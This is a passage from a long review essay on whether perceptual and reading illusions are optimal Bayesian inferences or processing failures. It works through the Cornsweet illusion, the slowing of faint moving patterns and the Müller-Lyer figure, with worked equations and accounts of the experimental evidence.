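# Are Illusions Correct Inferences or Failures? Bayesian Accounts of Illusions in Perception and Language, and Their Critics

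## Two explanations of illusions, and the mathematics behind one of them

An illusion is a systematic gap between how something looks, sounds or reads and what is there. Psychologists have studied visual illusions since the nineteenth century, mainly to learn how ordinary vision works. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have a smaller set of sentences that most readers misunderstand in the same way. Some researchers hold that an illusion is the answer a well-designed system should reach when its evidence is noisy or ambiguous. Others hold that it is an error that shows where perception or comprehension fails.

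In the Cornsweet illusion, two grey areas lie side by side and send the same amount of light to the eye, except in a strip along their border, where one area gradually brightens towards the edge and the other gradually darkens. Viewers see the whole of the first area as lighter than the whole of the second. Illusions also occur in reading, as with the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it as advice to look after even minor head injuries, but its literal meaning is the opposite, that any head injury, however trivial, may be ignored.

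In *Free-Energy and Illusions*, the neuroscientists Brown and Friston (2012) call illusory percepts "optimal", meaning that they explain sensory input by its "most likely cause". On their account, the Cornsweet figure misleads people only because an experimenter has built it in an unlikely way. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson treats illusions as failures. He has joked that books called "Optical Illusions" should be called "Brain Failures", since they show "a complete failure of human perception". The joke dates from 2009 or earlier, because a newsgroup member praised it in a reply to New (2009), who had recommended one of Tyson's lectures in *Neil Tyson*. Tyson made the point seriously in an interview with Mooney, *Neil Tyson on the Paradox of Our Brains*, where he argued that science exists in large measure because "the data taking faculties of the human body are faulty".

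On StarTalk's *The Science of Illusion with Teller*, the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde took a position between these two, telling Tyson that illusions are useful because they come with the shortcuts that let people react quickly with limited neural machinery. On this view, evolution produces what is "just good enough", which is a weaker claim than Brown and Friston's claim of optimality. Much of the evidence offered for the stronger claim supports only the weaker one.

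Any of these claims needs a definition of "illusion" that does not settle the matter in advance. In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, the psychologist Gregory (1997) found the word surprisingly hard to define. If an illusion is any departure from reality as physics describes it, then nearly all perception is illusory, since physics does not include colours as people see them. Gregory therefore limited the word to systematic discrepancies from simple measurements, such as those made with rulers, light meters and clocks. For sentences, the literal meaning can serve as the standard instead. An illusion here is a percept or reading that departs systematically from what is measurably there or literally said. This definition is good enough for sorting cases, though some philosophers and vision scientists doubt that "illusion" and "failure" are sound concepts at all.

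### From Helmholtz to Bayesian vision science

Cavanagh (2025), in *Unconscious Inference*, traces the idea that seeing involves inference to Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote on optics more than 800 years before Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist usually credited with it. In the 1860s Helmholtz argued that the signals from the eyes contain too little information to determine what is out there, and that people supply the rest by "unconscious inference" from past experience. An essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) explains how Helmholtz compared this inference to a syllogism. The major premise is a store of long-forgotten experiences, the minor premise is the present sensation, and the conclusion is "a kind of bet" about the world.

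Helmholtz also gave a general rule, which *The Helmholtz move* quotes, that people see whatever objects would have to be there to produce the same impression on the nervous system. The rule covers illusions without any extra assumption. For example, people see a glow when they press on a closed eye because when the retina responds, the cause is nearly always light. Many psychologists rejected the theory because they thought inference was conscious by definition. Helmholtz had already granted that the process might differ from conscious reasoning, and claimed only that its results were equivalent to conclusions. Modern models likewise match the results an inference would give, but often leave open how the brain produces them.

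Gregory described perceptions as hypotheses, a view he called a small step from Helmholtz. Like scientific hypotheses, perceptions go beyond the data and can go wrong in the same way. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Gregory proposed that viewers apply a rule for judging size at a distance to marks on flat paper. On this account, the physiology works normally and the knowledge behind the rule is sound, but it does not fit this object. Both camps can reasonably cite Gregory, because he gave the inference view its central idea but also classed such illusions as errors due to "misapplied" knowledge.

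Gregory did not think every illusion was of this kind. After-images, for instance, come almost entirely from local losses of pigment in the retina after strong or prolonged light, and no assumption about the world is needed to explain them. He attributed the café wall illusion, in which parallel rows of tiles look wedge-shaped, to neural signals, because it depends on brightness and vanishes when the "mortar" lines are lighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones. An advocate of the inference view can accept all this, and would face a problem only if the illusions that seem to depend on knowledge could also be explained without assumptions about the world.

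Gregory also drew a parallel with language, sorting illusions into ambiguities, distortions, paradoxes and fictions and matching each type with a sentence. He paired the impossible Penrose triangle, for example, with "she's a dark haired blonde". The parallel is suggestive but loose, because readers notice that something is wrong with that sentence. They usually notice nothing wrong with the head-injury sentence, which is the kind of case that resembles a visual illusion.

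### Rational analysis and levels of explanation

Claiming that an illusion is what a good system would produce requires a way to work out what a good system would do. John R. Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied a general method around 1990 and called it rational analysis. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991, online 2011) proposes predicting behaviour from the statistics of the environment instead of from assumptions about the structure of the mind. The method assumes that cognition responds optimally to those statistics.

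Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, set out the steps and work through them for forgetting.

1. State the goal. A memory system should make each item available in line with the probability that the person will need it.
2. Model the environment. A fact about Iraq that came up one sentence ago will probably help with the next sentence, while one that last came up several days ago probably will not.
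3. Assume as little as possible about computational limits. Anderson assumes only a search through items one at a time, with a fixed cost C for each.
4. Derive the best behaviour. If p is the probability that an item is needed and G is the gain from retrieving it, the search should stop when pG falls below C.
5. Compare the result with the experimental evidence.
6. Revise the theory and repeat.

In Anderson's model of the environment, p declines as a power function of the time t since an item was last used, p = A·t^(−k), so memory should fade quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Human forgetting has roughly this shape, so it now looks like a sensible policy rather than a defect of storage. Proponents of the inference view want to explain illusions in the same way. *The rational analysis of mind and behavior* (2000) applies this approach to reasoning, reinterpreting experiments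 that people usually cite as proof of human irrationality.

The weak point is step 2, because a theorist who is free to assume any environment can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records the complaint that such models are "just-so" stories. Anderson and Lael Schooler partly answered this complaint for memory by counting how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines and finding statistics close to those the model assumed. Anderson and colleagues later changed the model in response to much larger collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments, which suggests that checking it against such data was a real test. For an illusion, the corresponding question is whether anyone has measured the prior or merely picked one that predicts the illusion.

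Chater and Oaksford's second caution is that a good system need not resemble the best one. A salesman looking for the shortest route through many towns may find several routes that are nearly as short as the best one but quite different from it. A close match between people and an optimal model is therefore informative, but a mismatch does not show that people are doing badly.

David Marr took a similar approach to Anderson's in vision science. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing device, using a cash register as his example. The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because addition follows the rules people accept for bills, such as that the order of the goods should not change the total. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, including the notation and steps it uses. The third level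 is the hardware, which might be cogs or transistors. Marr thought the first level was the most important, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

Rational analysis and most Bayesian models of perception belong to the computational level. The Bayesian models often serve as ideal observers, which make the best possible use of the evidence and so provide a standard for human performance. Washington University in St. Louis' *Bayesian Perception* warns that performance close to this standard does not show that the brain carries out the model's calculations, because quite different algorithms can give nearly the same answers. Colombo and Seriès treat the step from Bayesian observers to Bayesian brains as a question in its own right.

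The levels matter for illusions because the two views often address different ones. Marr observed that different algorithms for the same task fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information, so illusions are good evidence about algorithms. Someone can explain the steps that produce an illusion without contradicting someone who explains why a system with those steps does well overall. But they do disagree if one says the system gave the best available answer and the other says it could have given a better one.

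### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The inference view gets its precision from Bayes' rule:

P(state | evidence) = P(evidence | state) × P(state) / P(evidence)

Here P(state) is the prior, the probability the system assigns to a state of the world before the present evidence arrives. P(evidence | state) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if that state were the true one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the state after the system combines the prior and the likelihood. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one. The noisy-channel account of reading, in which readers allow for errors in the sentence they received, uses the same rule with intended sentences in place of states of the world.

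The Cornsweet figure could come from paint that shades off towards an edge, under even light, or from two evenly painted surfaces, one lighter than the other, under light that varies gradually. Both would send exactly the same pattern to the eye, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior odds depend only on the prior. If the second arrangement is nine times as common in a viewer's surroundings, its posterior probability is 0.9. A viewer who sees two different greys will then be right nine times out of ten, but wrong about the printed figure, which is an example of the first arrangement.

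The best answer depends on how bad each possible error would be, as well as on the posterior. Martinez-Conde's example on StarTalk was a large blurry animal running at you. Fleeing from a supposed lion that is really a tiger does no harm, while waiting for a better look may get you killed. When some errors are so much worse than others, it can be right to act on a possibility that is probably false. "Optimal" therefore means having the lowest expected harm from error, given a stated prior, noise and measure of how bad each error would be. Brown and Friston's "most likely cause" is the optimal answer when all errors are equally bad.

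For quantities such as length or speed, most models use Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, which keep the algebra simple. Let the prior have mean μ and variance V, and let the measurement m equal the true value plus noise with mean zero and variance N. The posterior is then also Gaussian, with

mean = μ + [V / (V + N)] × (m − μ)

variance = V × N / (V + N)

The estimate starts at the usual value and moves part of the way towards the measurement, by a fraction that depends on how much the world varies compared with the noise. University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* expresses this in terms of precision, the inverse of variance, so that a more precise prior pulls the estimate more strongly towards itself. If errors are penalised by their square, the posterior mean is the best single estimate.

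Now put in numbers. Let the true value s have mean 0 and variance 4, and let the noise also have variance 4. The fraction is 4 / (4 + 4), or one half, so the Bayesian estimate is m/2. Since m is s plus the noise n, the estimate misses by

(s + n)/2 − s = (n − s)/2

and for any particular s the average squared miss is (4 + s²)/4. Across all the values that occur in this world, s² averages 4, which gives a mean squared error of 2. Someone who simply reports the raw measurement has a mean squared error of 4, the variance of the noise. Halving every measurement cuts the error by half.

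But that is an average over the whole world, and it hides a lot of variation.

| True value | Average Bayesian estimate | Bayesian squared error | Raw squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

When the true value is 6, the Bayesian method has an average squared error of 10, against 4 for the other method. Bias accounts for 9 of the 10, since the Bayesian estimates centre on 3. The two methods have equal error where s² = 12, about 3.5 on either side of zero, and roughly 92% of true values fall within those limits. The Bayesian rule does badly at values as extreme as 6 but is still best on average, because such values occur only about once in 370 times.

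Of the two observers, only the Bayesian one has an illusion, even though its errors are smaller on the whole. The observer who reports raw measurements makes larger errors, but they scatter evenly around the true value and so leave no systematic discrepancy. The Bayesian observer's errors all lean towards zero. An experimenter who repeatedly shows the value 6 will find that this observer reports about 3 on average, and will call the difference an illusion. But the observer knows only the measurement m. When m is 6, the true value is usually smaller, and 3 is the best available estimate. If 6 did keep coming up, a good observer ought eventually to learn a new prior.

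Brown and Friston's model of the Cornsweet effect applies the same reasoning to a whole image. They treat the light that reaches the eye as the product of illumination and surface reflectance. Under their prior, illumination varies smoothly across space and reflectance consists of uniform patches, with fine detail less probable than coarse. Edwin Land and John McCann had already separated surface colour from lighting by assuming that lighting changes gradually and surfaces change sharply. Marr described their work, although he no longer believed it was a correct analysis of colour vision.

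Given the Cornsweet pattern, the model infers two surfaces of different lightness. Brown and Friston represent higher contrast as higher precision in the sensory signal. As contrast rises, the model predicts that a viewer will first see a flat field, then the Cornsweet effect, and then additional stripes called Mach bands. At very high contrast, the evidence should outweigh the prior, and the viewer should see the pattern as it is.

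They tested this with displays that lasted a fifth of a second. Nineteen people compared the illusion with a real step in brightness, and eight reported whether they saw Mach bands. The Cornsweet effect did appear at lower contrasts than the bands, and reports of bands rose with contrast to about 75%. This is moderate evidence for optimality. Brown and Friston chose their priors for plausibility, estimated five coefficients from the data to link the model to people's answers, and call the fit for the Cornsweet effect "less convincing" than the fit for the bands. Their analysis also suggested that the contrasts at which the illusion should disappear are too high to produce in practice. A study they cite by Dale Purves and colleagues probably provides better support. It found that the illusion is easier to elicit when the surrounding scene implies a gradient of light, as one would expect if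 viewers were attributing the pattern to the lighting.

### What a failure would be

Calling an illusion a "brain failure" doesn't explain it unless we also say what has failed. The system may be applying a rule in conditions that don't suit it. Suppose the observer in the worked example learned to halve measurements in fog, where the noise has variance 4, and still halves them on a clear day, when the variance is 1. The best fraction on the clear day is 4/5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.8. Halving gives 1.25, which is worse than the error of 1 from reporting the raw measurement. In fog, an observer who always halves and one who adjusts to the noise would both report about 3 for a true value of 6, so that answer can't distinguish them. We can distinguish them by changing the noise and checking whether the observer adjusts.

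A system may also lose information. When a text repeats the word "the", particularly across a line break, readers often skip the repetition and cannot give the skipped word its proper weight later. In the Gaussian world, an observer who discards the measurement and always answers 0 has a mean squared error of 4, twice the lowest error achievable with the measurement. Whether losing information counts as a failure depends on the resources needed to keep it, and therefore on the limits assumed in step 3 of the rational analysis.

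The system may also reach a first answer and not check it. Cavanagh describes vision as a loop in which a distinctive cue prompts a guess and other features of the image then confirm it or count against it, all within about a tenth to a third of a second. In one of his examples, a photograph of a beach shows a torso whose head is out of sight and, below it, another person's head on the sand. Viewers at first join the two into one body, then correct themselves a moment later. Cavanagh adds that Bayes' rule ranks existing hypotheses but does not generate them, so a system could weigh its candidates perfectly and still go wrong because the right one was not among them. If the observer in the numerical example uses a second, equally noisy measurement instead of stopping after the first, the mean squared error falls from 2 to about 1.3.

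In research on language, the best-known failure account is good-enough processing, the theory that people often analyse a sentence superficially, going only as far as their purpose seems to require. They can then arrive at a plausible meaning that the words and grammar do not support, without noticing the error.

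## Faint patterns that seem to move slowly

Motion offers a better test of the inference view than the Cornsweet figure, because an experimenter can set the true speed exactly and weaken the evidence in small steps. In 1982 the psychologist Peter Thompson reported that a drifting pattern of stripes appears to slow down when its contrast falls. Contrast is the difference between the light and dark stripes, on a scale from 0 for uniform grey to 1 for the greatest possible difference. *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* (Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, 2014) reports that most later studies found the same slowing, now known as the Thompson effect. It also occurs with more natural scenes, such as a simulated view from a moving car.

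Contrast can change apparent direction too. A thin, tilted rhombus that moves horizontally seems to move diagonally when it is faint, and horizontally when its contrast is high. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally whatever its contrast. Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, call this an "odd combination of facts" and note that researchers had typically attributed such illusions to an imprecise neural mechanism.

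The rhombus's edges make its motion ambiguous. When a long straight edge slides along its own length, the view through a small window over it doesn't change. The window shows only the part of the motion at right angles to the edge, so an upright edge that seems to drift to the right may really be moving diagonally and faster. This problem arises constantly in early vision because neurons there respond to small regions of the scene. Two edges with different orientations resolve the ambiguity, since only one velocity fits both, but the result is unreliable if the orientations are nearly the same.

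### A prior for slow motion

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained both effects with two assumptions: the first measurements of motion contain noise, and slow motions are more common than fast ones. Suppose that a moving pattern carries its brightness along unchanged. Then at every point

Ix·vx + Iy·vy + It = 0

Here vx and vy are the horizontal and vertical velocities, Ix and Iy are the rates at which brightness changes across space in those directions, and It is the rate at which it changes over time. This is one equation with two unknowns, which is the ambiguity of the single edge again. Now add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the measurement of It, and give velocity a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance P. The most probable velocity is the one that minimises

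Σ(Ix·vx + Iy·vy + It)² / 2σ² + (vx² + vy²) / 2P

The first term penalises velocities that fit the image badly, and the second penalises fast ones.

For upright stripes that drift sideways at speed v, Iy is zero and It equals −Ix·v. Doubling the contrast c doubles every Ix, so the sum of Ix² is g·c² for some constant g. The quantity to minimise is then g·c²(vx − v)² / 2σ² + vx² / 2P, and its minimum lies at

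estimated speed = v × c² / (c² + k), where k = σ² / (g·P)

This is the fraction V / (V + N), where the noise variance N grows as contrast falls. If k is 0.04, a pattern at full contrast appears to move at 1/1.04, or 0.96, of its true speed. At a contrast of 0.2, c² is also 0.04, so the pattern appears to move at half its true speed. To look as fast as the full-contrast pattern, the faint one would have to move 1.92 times as fast. The model wrongly predicts the same ratio at every speed.

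The rhombus needs no further assumptions. Take a thin one that moves to the right, with its short axis pointing 45° below the horizontal and its two pairs of edges differing in orientation by 40°. Its motion has two equal parts, one across the rhombus and one along its length. Both pairs of edges roughly face the short axis, so they give good evidence about the first part and poor evidence about the second. If each pair carries the same weight as the stripes did, the model keeps these fractions of the two parts:

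across: 2cos²20°·c² / (2cos²20°·c² + k)

along: 2sin²20°·c² / (2sin²20°·c² + k)

When k is 0.04 and contrast is full, these are 98% and 85%, and the estimated direction is only about 4° below horizontal. At a contrast of 0.2, they fall to 64% and 19%, and the estimated direction is about 28° below horizontal. In a fat rhombus whose edges meet at right angles, both parts shrink equally, so the shape seems to slow down without changing direction.

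The same equations apply to plaids, which are two overlaid gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) that drift in different directions. If the gratings are at right angles and have contrasts of 0.2 and 0.1, the model keeps half of the first grating's motion but only a fifth of the second's, so the plaid seems to veer towards the stronger grating. With contrasts of 1 and 0.5, the fractions are 96% and 86%, and the plaid hardly veers. In 1990, Leland Stone and colleagues found that people also show a bias towards the stronger grating, and that this bias varies with overall contrast.

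One small model produces all these effects, which is good evidence for it, especially as hardly anyone had thought of them as sensible behaviour. Geisler and Kersten praised it for this, but noted that its quantitative predictions were imperfect. They called the exact shape of the prior "just an educated guess" and recommended measuring natural scenes instead. The model also left out biological constraints, such as the limited range and speed of neural responses, and Weiss and colleagues themselves showed that adding plausible ones improved the fit. Geisler and Kersten also questioned the rule of picking the most probable velocity, though they expected another rule to make little difference here.

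### Recovering the prior from people's judgements

Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, replaced the educated guess with an estimate for each observer. On each trial, two patches of drifting stripes appeared for one second on either side of a fixation mark, and the observer chose the one that looked faster. A reference patch had one of two contrasts and a speed between 0.5 and 12 degrees of visual angle per second. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) The other patch's contrast ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, and a computer adjusted its speed until the two patches looked about equally fast. Five people each made 5,760 choices, 80 in each of 72 conditions.

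The slowing alone would not have been enough, because a steep prior with little noise can produce the same bias as a shallow prior with a lot. Stocker and Simoncelli separated the two by also using the scatter in each person's choices. In their model, for a true speed v,

average perceived speed = v + a·σ²

variance of perceived speed ≈ σ²

where a is the slope of the logarithm of the prior near v, negative if slower speeds are more probable. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree per second and that a pattern moving at 4 appears on average to move at 3.5. The slope must then be −0.5. If higher contrast halves the noise, σ² drops to 0.25 and the same slope predicts a perceived speed of 3.875. People can only say which of two patterns looks faster, so the experiment measures differences between such biases. But with enough pairs of contrasts and speeds, one can work out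 the slope at each speed and join the slopes up into a complete prior.

For all five observers, the recovered prior was highest at the lowest speed and fell steadily as speed increased. It fell much less sharply than the Gaussian that Weiss and colleagues had assumed, so fast motion was improbable but not extremely so. In an earlier experiment with two people, Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, had found that probability fell roughly as speed to the power −1.4.

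The new model had 18 adjustable numbers per person and fitted almost as well as separate curves for every condition, which needed 144. The older Gaussian models fitted much worse, and for some people hardly better than random guessing. This comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage, because most of the data came from trials where the patterns looked equally fast and people were more or less guessing. The data also contradicted the constant ratio. Faint patterns looked slower at low speeds, but the effect weakened as speed rose and had vanished for some observers at 12 degrees per second.

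These results show that a slow-motion prior can describe people's choices in detail, but not that the prior is correct, because it was estimated from those same choices rather than from motion in the world. Stocker and Simoncelli asked for a further test of whether the prior and noise estimated for each person also predict that person's behaviour in a different motion task.

### Is the world slow?

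Anderson and Schooler could check their model of memory against newspaper headlines, but a prior for speed is harder to check because motion on the retina depends on how people move their eyes, head and body as well as on what is moving around them. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* notes this difficulty and contrasts speed with orientation, where researchers found that priors recovered from people's judgements matched the distribution of edges in photographs. The review also describes an attempt to overcome the difficulty. When people walk or follow an object with their eyes, the scene flows outwards at the edges of their vision, so a prior learned from experience should favour slow motion near the centre of gaze but outward motion further out. The review treats this work as a strong indication that people's priors match their surroundings.

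More direct measurements have since appeared. Muller, Matthis and colleagues (2023), in *Retinal motion statistics during natural locomotion*, studied the motion that reaches the eye as people walk. Salisbury and Palmer (2025), in *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes*, tracked individual points in films of natural scenes and found that velocities have heavy tails, meaning that fast motions are more common than in a Gaussian with the same spread. Stocker and Simoncelli had recovered the same general shape from people's choices almost twenty years earlier. The agreement is encouraging but not decisive, because a film leaves out the viewer's own eye movements and many quantities in nature have heavy tails.

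### When faint patterns look faster

Any prior that falls steadily with speed implies that faint patterns should never look faster than they are. But Thompson originally also reported that lowering the contrast made patterns look faster above about 8 cycles per second (8 stripes passing a given point each second). Ten years later, Stone and Thompson used a stricter procedure and could not collect reliable data at those speeds. *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast* (Thompson, Brooks and Hammett, 2005) later confirmed the reversal.

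They explained it without a prior, using a ratio model. In this model, the brain has one mechanism tuned to slow change and another tuned to fast change, and it estimates speed from the ratio of their responses. Each response levels off as it grows, so the more strongly driven mechanism loses less when contrast falls. Suppose a mechanism's response is d·c / (d·c + 0.5), where c is contrast and d is how strongly the pattern drives the mechanism. A slow pattern might have d = 4 for the slow mechanism and d = 1 for the fast one. The ratio of fast to slow is then 0.75 at full contrast and 0.375 at a contrast of 0.1, so the faint pattern looks slower. For a fast pattern, with the two values of d swapped, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 2.67 and the faint pattern looks faster.

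Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, looked for a case where the two models make different predictions. Five people compared the speeds of patterns with contrasts of 0.1 and 0.7, in bright light and in light ten times dimmer. In bright light, the faint patterns looked slower at 2, 4 and 8 cycles per second and faster at 16. In dim light, the slowing was weaker, and it disappeared at 8 cycles per second. The ratio model predicts this shift if dim light weakens the slow mechanism more than the fast one, as recordings from retinal cells suggest.

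Hassan and Hammett also found that the smallest difference in speed people could detect was about the same at both contrasts and both light levels. This may be a bigger problem for the Bayesian explanation than the reversal, because the explanation requires perception of speed to be noisier for faint patterns, which should make differences in speed harder to detect. But they tested only five people, so their result is weak evidence that there is no difference, and Stocker and Simoncelli's estimates of noise did rise as contrast fell.

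Moving objects look faster in dim light, which raises a related problem for the Bayesian account. People do worse on most measures of sensitivity to motion in dim light, and a slow-motion prior should have more influence when the evidence is poor, so the objects should look slower. Freeman and Powell (2022), in *Perceived speed at low luminance*, give this as the reason the account "seems defeated". Hammett, Champion and colleagues (2006) had already offered people's judgements of speed in dim light as evidence against the account in *Perceptual distortions of speed at low luminance*.

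Bayesians have two replies to the reversal. Stocker and Simoncelli saw no reversal up to 12 degrees per second, where their observers stopped giving reliable answers, but said their model could fit one if the prior rose again at high speeds. That change would make the model much less appealing, because the original prior had an independent justification and nobody has offered one for a prior that treats very fast motion as more common than fairly fast motion. The change might not even work. A prior that depends only on speed should put the reversal at the same speed whatever the width of the stripes, but in the data of Thompson and colleagues, as Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarise them, it came at 3 to 4 degrees per second for wide stripes and at 1.25 to 1.75 for stripes a quarter as wide.

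The other reply is that the reversal may not be real. Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested six people over five days, at speeds up to 12 degrees per second and with stripes as wide as those that had produced a reversal. The faint pattern looked faster to only one person, at the lowest contrasts and the highest speed, and that result was not statistically significant. They suggest that people who cannot tell which pattern is faster may use other strategies, such as choosing the more visible one, and that small differences in instructions can affect this.

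Their own data still posed a problem for the Bayesian model. As speed rose, the illusion weakened when both patterns had low contrast but grew stronger when both had higher contrast. A single prior for all contrasts cannot produce both effects. The ratio model could not fit the data by itself either, but feeding its output into the Bayesian model cut the remaining squared error by 31%. Hassan and Hammett object that this fit distorts the two mechanisms so much that they no longer resemble real neurons. Whether faint, fast patterns seem to speed up therefore remains unresolved, but even in the experiment most favourable to the Bayesian model, a slow-motion prior could not explain the results alone.

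### Contrast as evidence about speed

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, challenged the prior even in cases where faint patterns do look slow. They trained a small artificial neural network, MotionNet, to classify the speed and direction of moving fragments of photographs. They made 64,000 six-frame sequences, with equal numbers at each of eight speeds, and trained the network on a random 44,800 of them. The network classified new sequences correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 1.56% by chance.

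Slow motion was not more common than fast motion in MotionNet's training data, yet the network underestimated the speed of faint gratings and misjudged the direction of a thin, faint rhombus, much as people do. Rideaux and Welchman traced these errors to the network's offsets, which are fixed amounts added to each unit's activity regardless of the image. The rest of the activity shrinks as contrast falls, so the offsets matter most for faint images. After training, the units tuned to slow speeds had the highest offsets.

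Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to be similar in brightness, so a slowly moving fragment changes little from frame to frame, while a fast one sweeps across more varied parts of the scene. When contrast is measured over all points and frames together, it is slightly higher for faster motion, with a correlation of 0.19 across 5,000 sequences. Low contrast is therefore a weak sign that something is moving slowly.

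To test this explanation, Rideaux and Welchman altered the training images. A network trained on sequences in which slow fragments had the higher contrast gave higher speed estimates for faint patterns. Blurring the images, which makes neighbouring points more alike, strengthened the bias toward slow speeds, and sharpening them weakened it. But when they made slow sequences twice as common for one network and fast sequences twice as common for another, both still gave lower speed estimates for faint patterns. This shows that the link between contrast and speed can produce the illusion even if slow motion is not more common than fast. It is weaker evidence that a prevalence of slow motion could not also contribute, because a two-to-one ratio is mild compared with the power law that Stocker and Simoncelli recovered, which would fall about ninefold over the same range of speeds.

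The experiment on people bears more directly on the dispute. Eight observers compared a steady, high-contrast grating with one of three others: an identical grating, a fainter one, or one whose speed jittered from frame to frame around a fixed average. The jitter made judgements even less precise than low contrast did, so a general prior for slow motion should have made the jittering grating look slowest. Only the faint grating looked reliably slower than the identical one, and the difference between the faint and jittering gratings was also significant.

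This test can distinguish observers who adjust to noise from those who apply a fixed rule, and these observers did not adjust. A defender of the slow-motion prior can reply that the visual system may judge the quality of its evidence from contrast, which is usually a good guide, and be unable to account for artificial jitter. But perception would then be less than optimal, because the observer would not be making the best use of the evidence present. *Perceptual grouping reduces perceived speed but does not change uncertainty* reports a similar mismatch for a different illusion, in which moving dots look slower when viewers see them as parts of larger squares.

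Yu, Kemp and Domini's May 2026 conference poster, *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, questions whether low contrast makes speed estimates noisier. If it does, they argue, the smallest detectable difference in speed between a faint grating and a strong one should be the same whichever of the two the experimenter adjusts. They found that the difference had to be larger when the faint one was adjusted, and suggest that low contrast makes perceived speed rise less steeply with true speed instead of adding noise. Their result does not rule out the model of Weiss and colleagues. In that model, a grating with a contrast of 0.2 gains only half a degree per second in apparent speed for each degree per second of true speed, so an experimenter would have to change the faint grating's speed more to make a visible difference. The result is stronger evidence against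 Stocker and Simoncelli's simplifying assumption that the bias hardly changes over a small range of speeds.

### What the rival findings refute

Rideaux and Welchman do not reject inference. They write that one can describe their result in Bayesian terms, and that earlier models had "the wrong source of prior knowledge". Bayes' rule shows what they mean. If a viewer takes contrast itself as evidence, then

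P(speed | measurement, contrast) ∝ P(measurement | speed, contrast) × P(contrast | speed) × P(speed)

The slow-motion account puts the bias in the last term, whereas Rideaux and Welchman put it in the middle one. Suppose that slow and fast fragments are equally common, but 60% of slow ones are faint and only 40% of fast ones are. A faint fragment then has a 0.6 probability of being slow, even before the viewer measures its motion. Jitter doesn't change contrast, so on their account it shouldn't make a pattern seem slower, and in the experiment it didn't reliably do so.

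MotionNet is closer to a Bayesian model than Rideaux and Welchman suggest. They present it as different in kind because it adds its offsets, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies by a prior. But the network's last step exponentiates activity to turn it into probabilities, so adding a number before that step has the same effect as multiplying by a prior after it.

So their findings count against one prior as the main cause of the illusion, but leave open the view that the illusion is a reasonable inference from what natural scenes are like. The reversal at high speeds is a problem for both versions. Rideaux and Welchman say it is not obvious why the link between contrast and speed would make faint, fast things look faster, and suspect that such judgements may depend more on flicker than on speed. If the reversal holds up, the ratio model explains it better, without implying that the resulting percepts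 are the best available. Sotiropoulos and colleagues suggest that even this model could count as optimal given biological limits on the early stages of vision, but that defence would apply to almost any bias unless someone specified the limits in advance.

Changing what people see for long enough would be a more informative test. Sotiropoulos and colleagues showed fast patterns four times as often as slow ones, partly to see whether the prior would shift. They found no consistent change over five days, although earlier work by the same group had changed people's expectations about speed. On Rideaux and Welchman's account, more fast motion should make little difference, but scenes in which faint things move fast should weaken or even reverse the illusion, as they did in the network.

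## The Müller-Lyer lines and the phantom lighthouse

Priors for distance and length are easier to check against the world than a prior for speed. Researchers can use a laser scanner to measure the distance to everything in a scene, then work out what a viewer who knew those statistics should see. If the result matches an illusion, critics will find it much harder to object that the prior was chosen to fit. Researchers have tried this with the well-known Müller-Lyer lines and, more recently, with a lighthouse illusion that hardly anyone had studied.

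### A correction for distance

Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German sociologist, published his figure in 1889. It has two lines of equal length, each with a pair of short fins at both ends. On one line the fins fold back to form arrowheads. On the other they spread outwards, like the tail feathers of an arrow, and this line looks longer. Blessing and Svetlik (2007), in *How the Statistical Structure of the Environment Affects Perception of the Müller-Lyer*, had students adjust a plain line until it looked as long as each finned line. The two settings differed by about a quarter of the true length.

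The rule that Gregory thought viewers misapply to this figure is a correction for distance. A friend who walks away down the street casts a smaller and smaller image in the eye but doesn't seem to shrink, because the visual system allows for the growing distance. Psychologists call this size constancy. For small angles, measured in radians, the rule is

size = visual angle × distance

Tails resemble the far corner of a room, where the edges of the ceiling and floor run out towards the viewer. Arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside, where the edges recede from the viewer. If tails are a sign of greater distance, the same visual angle implies a longer line. For example, a line that covers 5 degrees of visual angle is about 35 cm long at 4 m and about 44 cm long at 5 m. To produce an illusion as large as the one Blessing and Svetlik measured, the visual system would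 have to treat the line with tails as roughly a quarter farther away than the other.

An obvious objection is that the figure looks flat. Gregory answered this in *Perceptual illusions and brain models* by removing the background. He made the figures glow in the dark and had people view them with one eye, so that neither visible paper nor stereoscopic vision could show them that the figure was flat. The arrows then generally looked like real corners.

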